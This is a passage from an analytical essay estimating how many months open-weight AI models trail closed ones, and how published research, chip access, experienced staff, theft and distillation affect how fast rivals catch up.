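Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had reached earlier. In the most recent figures, for December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its index, compared with three months in an earlier estimate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives 4.4 months, based on how long a task a model can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a lag of six to seven months in hacking skill.

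The gap is wider on tests that developers can't see. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on the private ones. CAISI found the same pattern with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which looked two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report. Companies can tune a model for a test they know, so the shortest estimates are probably too short. These estimates also compare only released models, and OpenAI's loss chart includes an internal model that is ahead of anything the company sells.

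These gaps set a rough upper limit on the delay for a strong rival, since a company that can match a leading model in three to ten months without the recipe should not need longer with it. The Soviet Union took four years to copy a proven bomb design, but it had to build an industry first.

The same gaps limit how much time a stolen recipe can save such a company. If a strong rival is eight months behind, it needs to gain only eight months to catch up, whatever the formula gives. A gain of 16 months would put it ahead of the lab it stole from, which is possible only if the lab's public models didn't yet use the recipe.

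### What the followers had to work with

The followers in these cases had several kinds of help, and outsiders can't separate the effects, so the cases don't show that tacit knowledge hardly slows anyone.

Published work helped followers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot a great deal. DeepSeek described its architecture in detail, and Moonshot built on a similar one. Neither had to discover that reasoning models were possible. But Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included its data recipe, so the followers had to work out for themselves what may be the most valuable part. Epoch AI suspects that better data, more than better algorithms, explains much of the recent progress.

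xAI's founding team came largely from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other established labs, so the company started with experience that no paper contains. Theft may also have played a part. Toner mentions a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal message channels in 2023 and took information about how the company develops its technology.

Computing power let xAI make up for weaker methods, while American export controls on advanced chips have held Chinese companies back. Some of the measured gap therefore comes from a shortage of chips, which a stolen recipe would not fix.

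Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is the hardest of these influences to measure. It can greatly reduce the computation needed for training. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities with about 3 percent of the computation used to train the original. Distillation also lets a rival do without some of the tacit knowledge, as it did for the groups that trained on R1's worked answers.

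Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models, in what it judged to be attempts at distillation. Toner thinks distillation clearly helps Chinese companies but is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they are so close behind. Distillation supplies training data for one part of a larger process, and the company still has to run the rest.

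Distillation also requires a stronger model to learn from, so it helps a rival catch up with the lab it stole from but not overtake it. To get ahead, the rival would have to extend the recipe, and Livermore's first designs failed at that stage.
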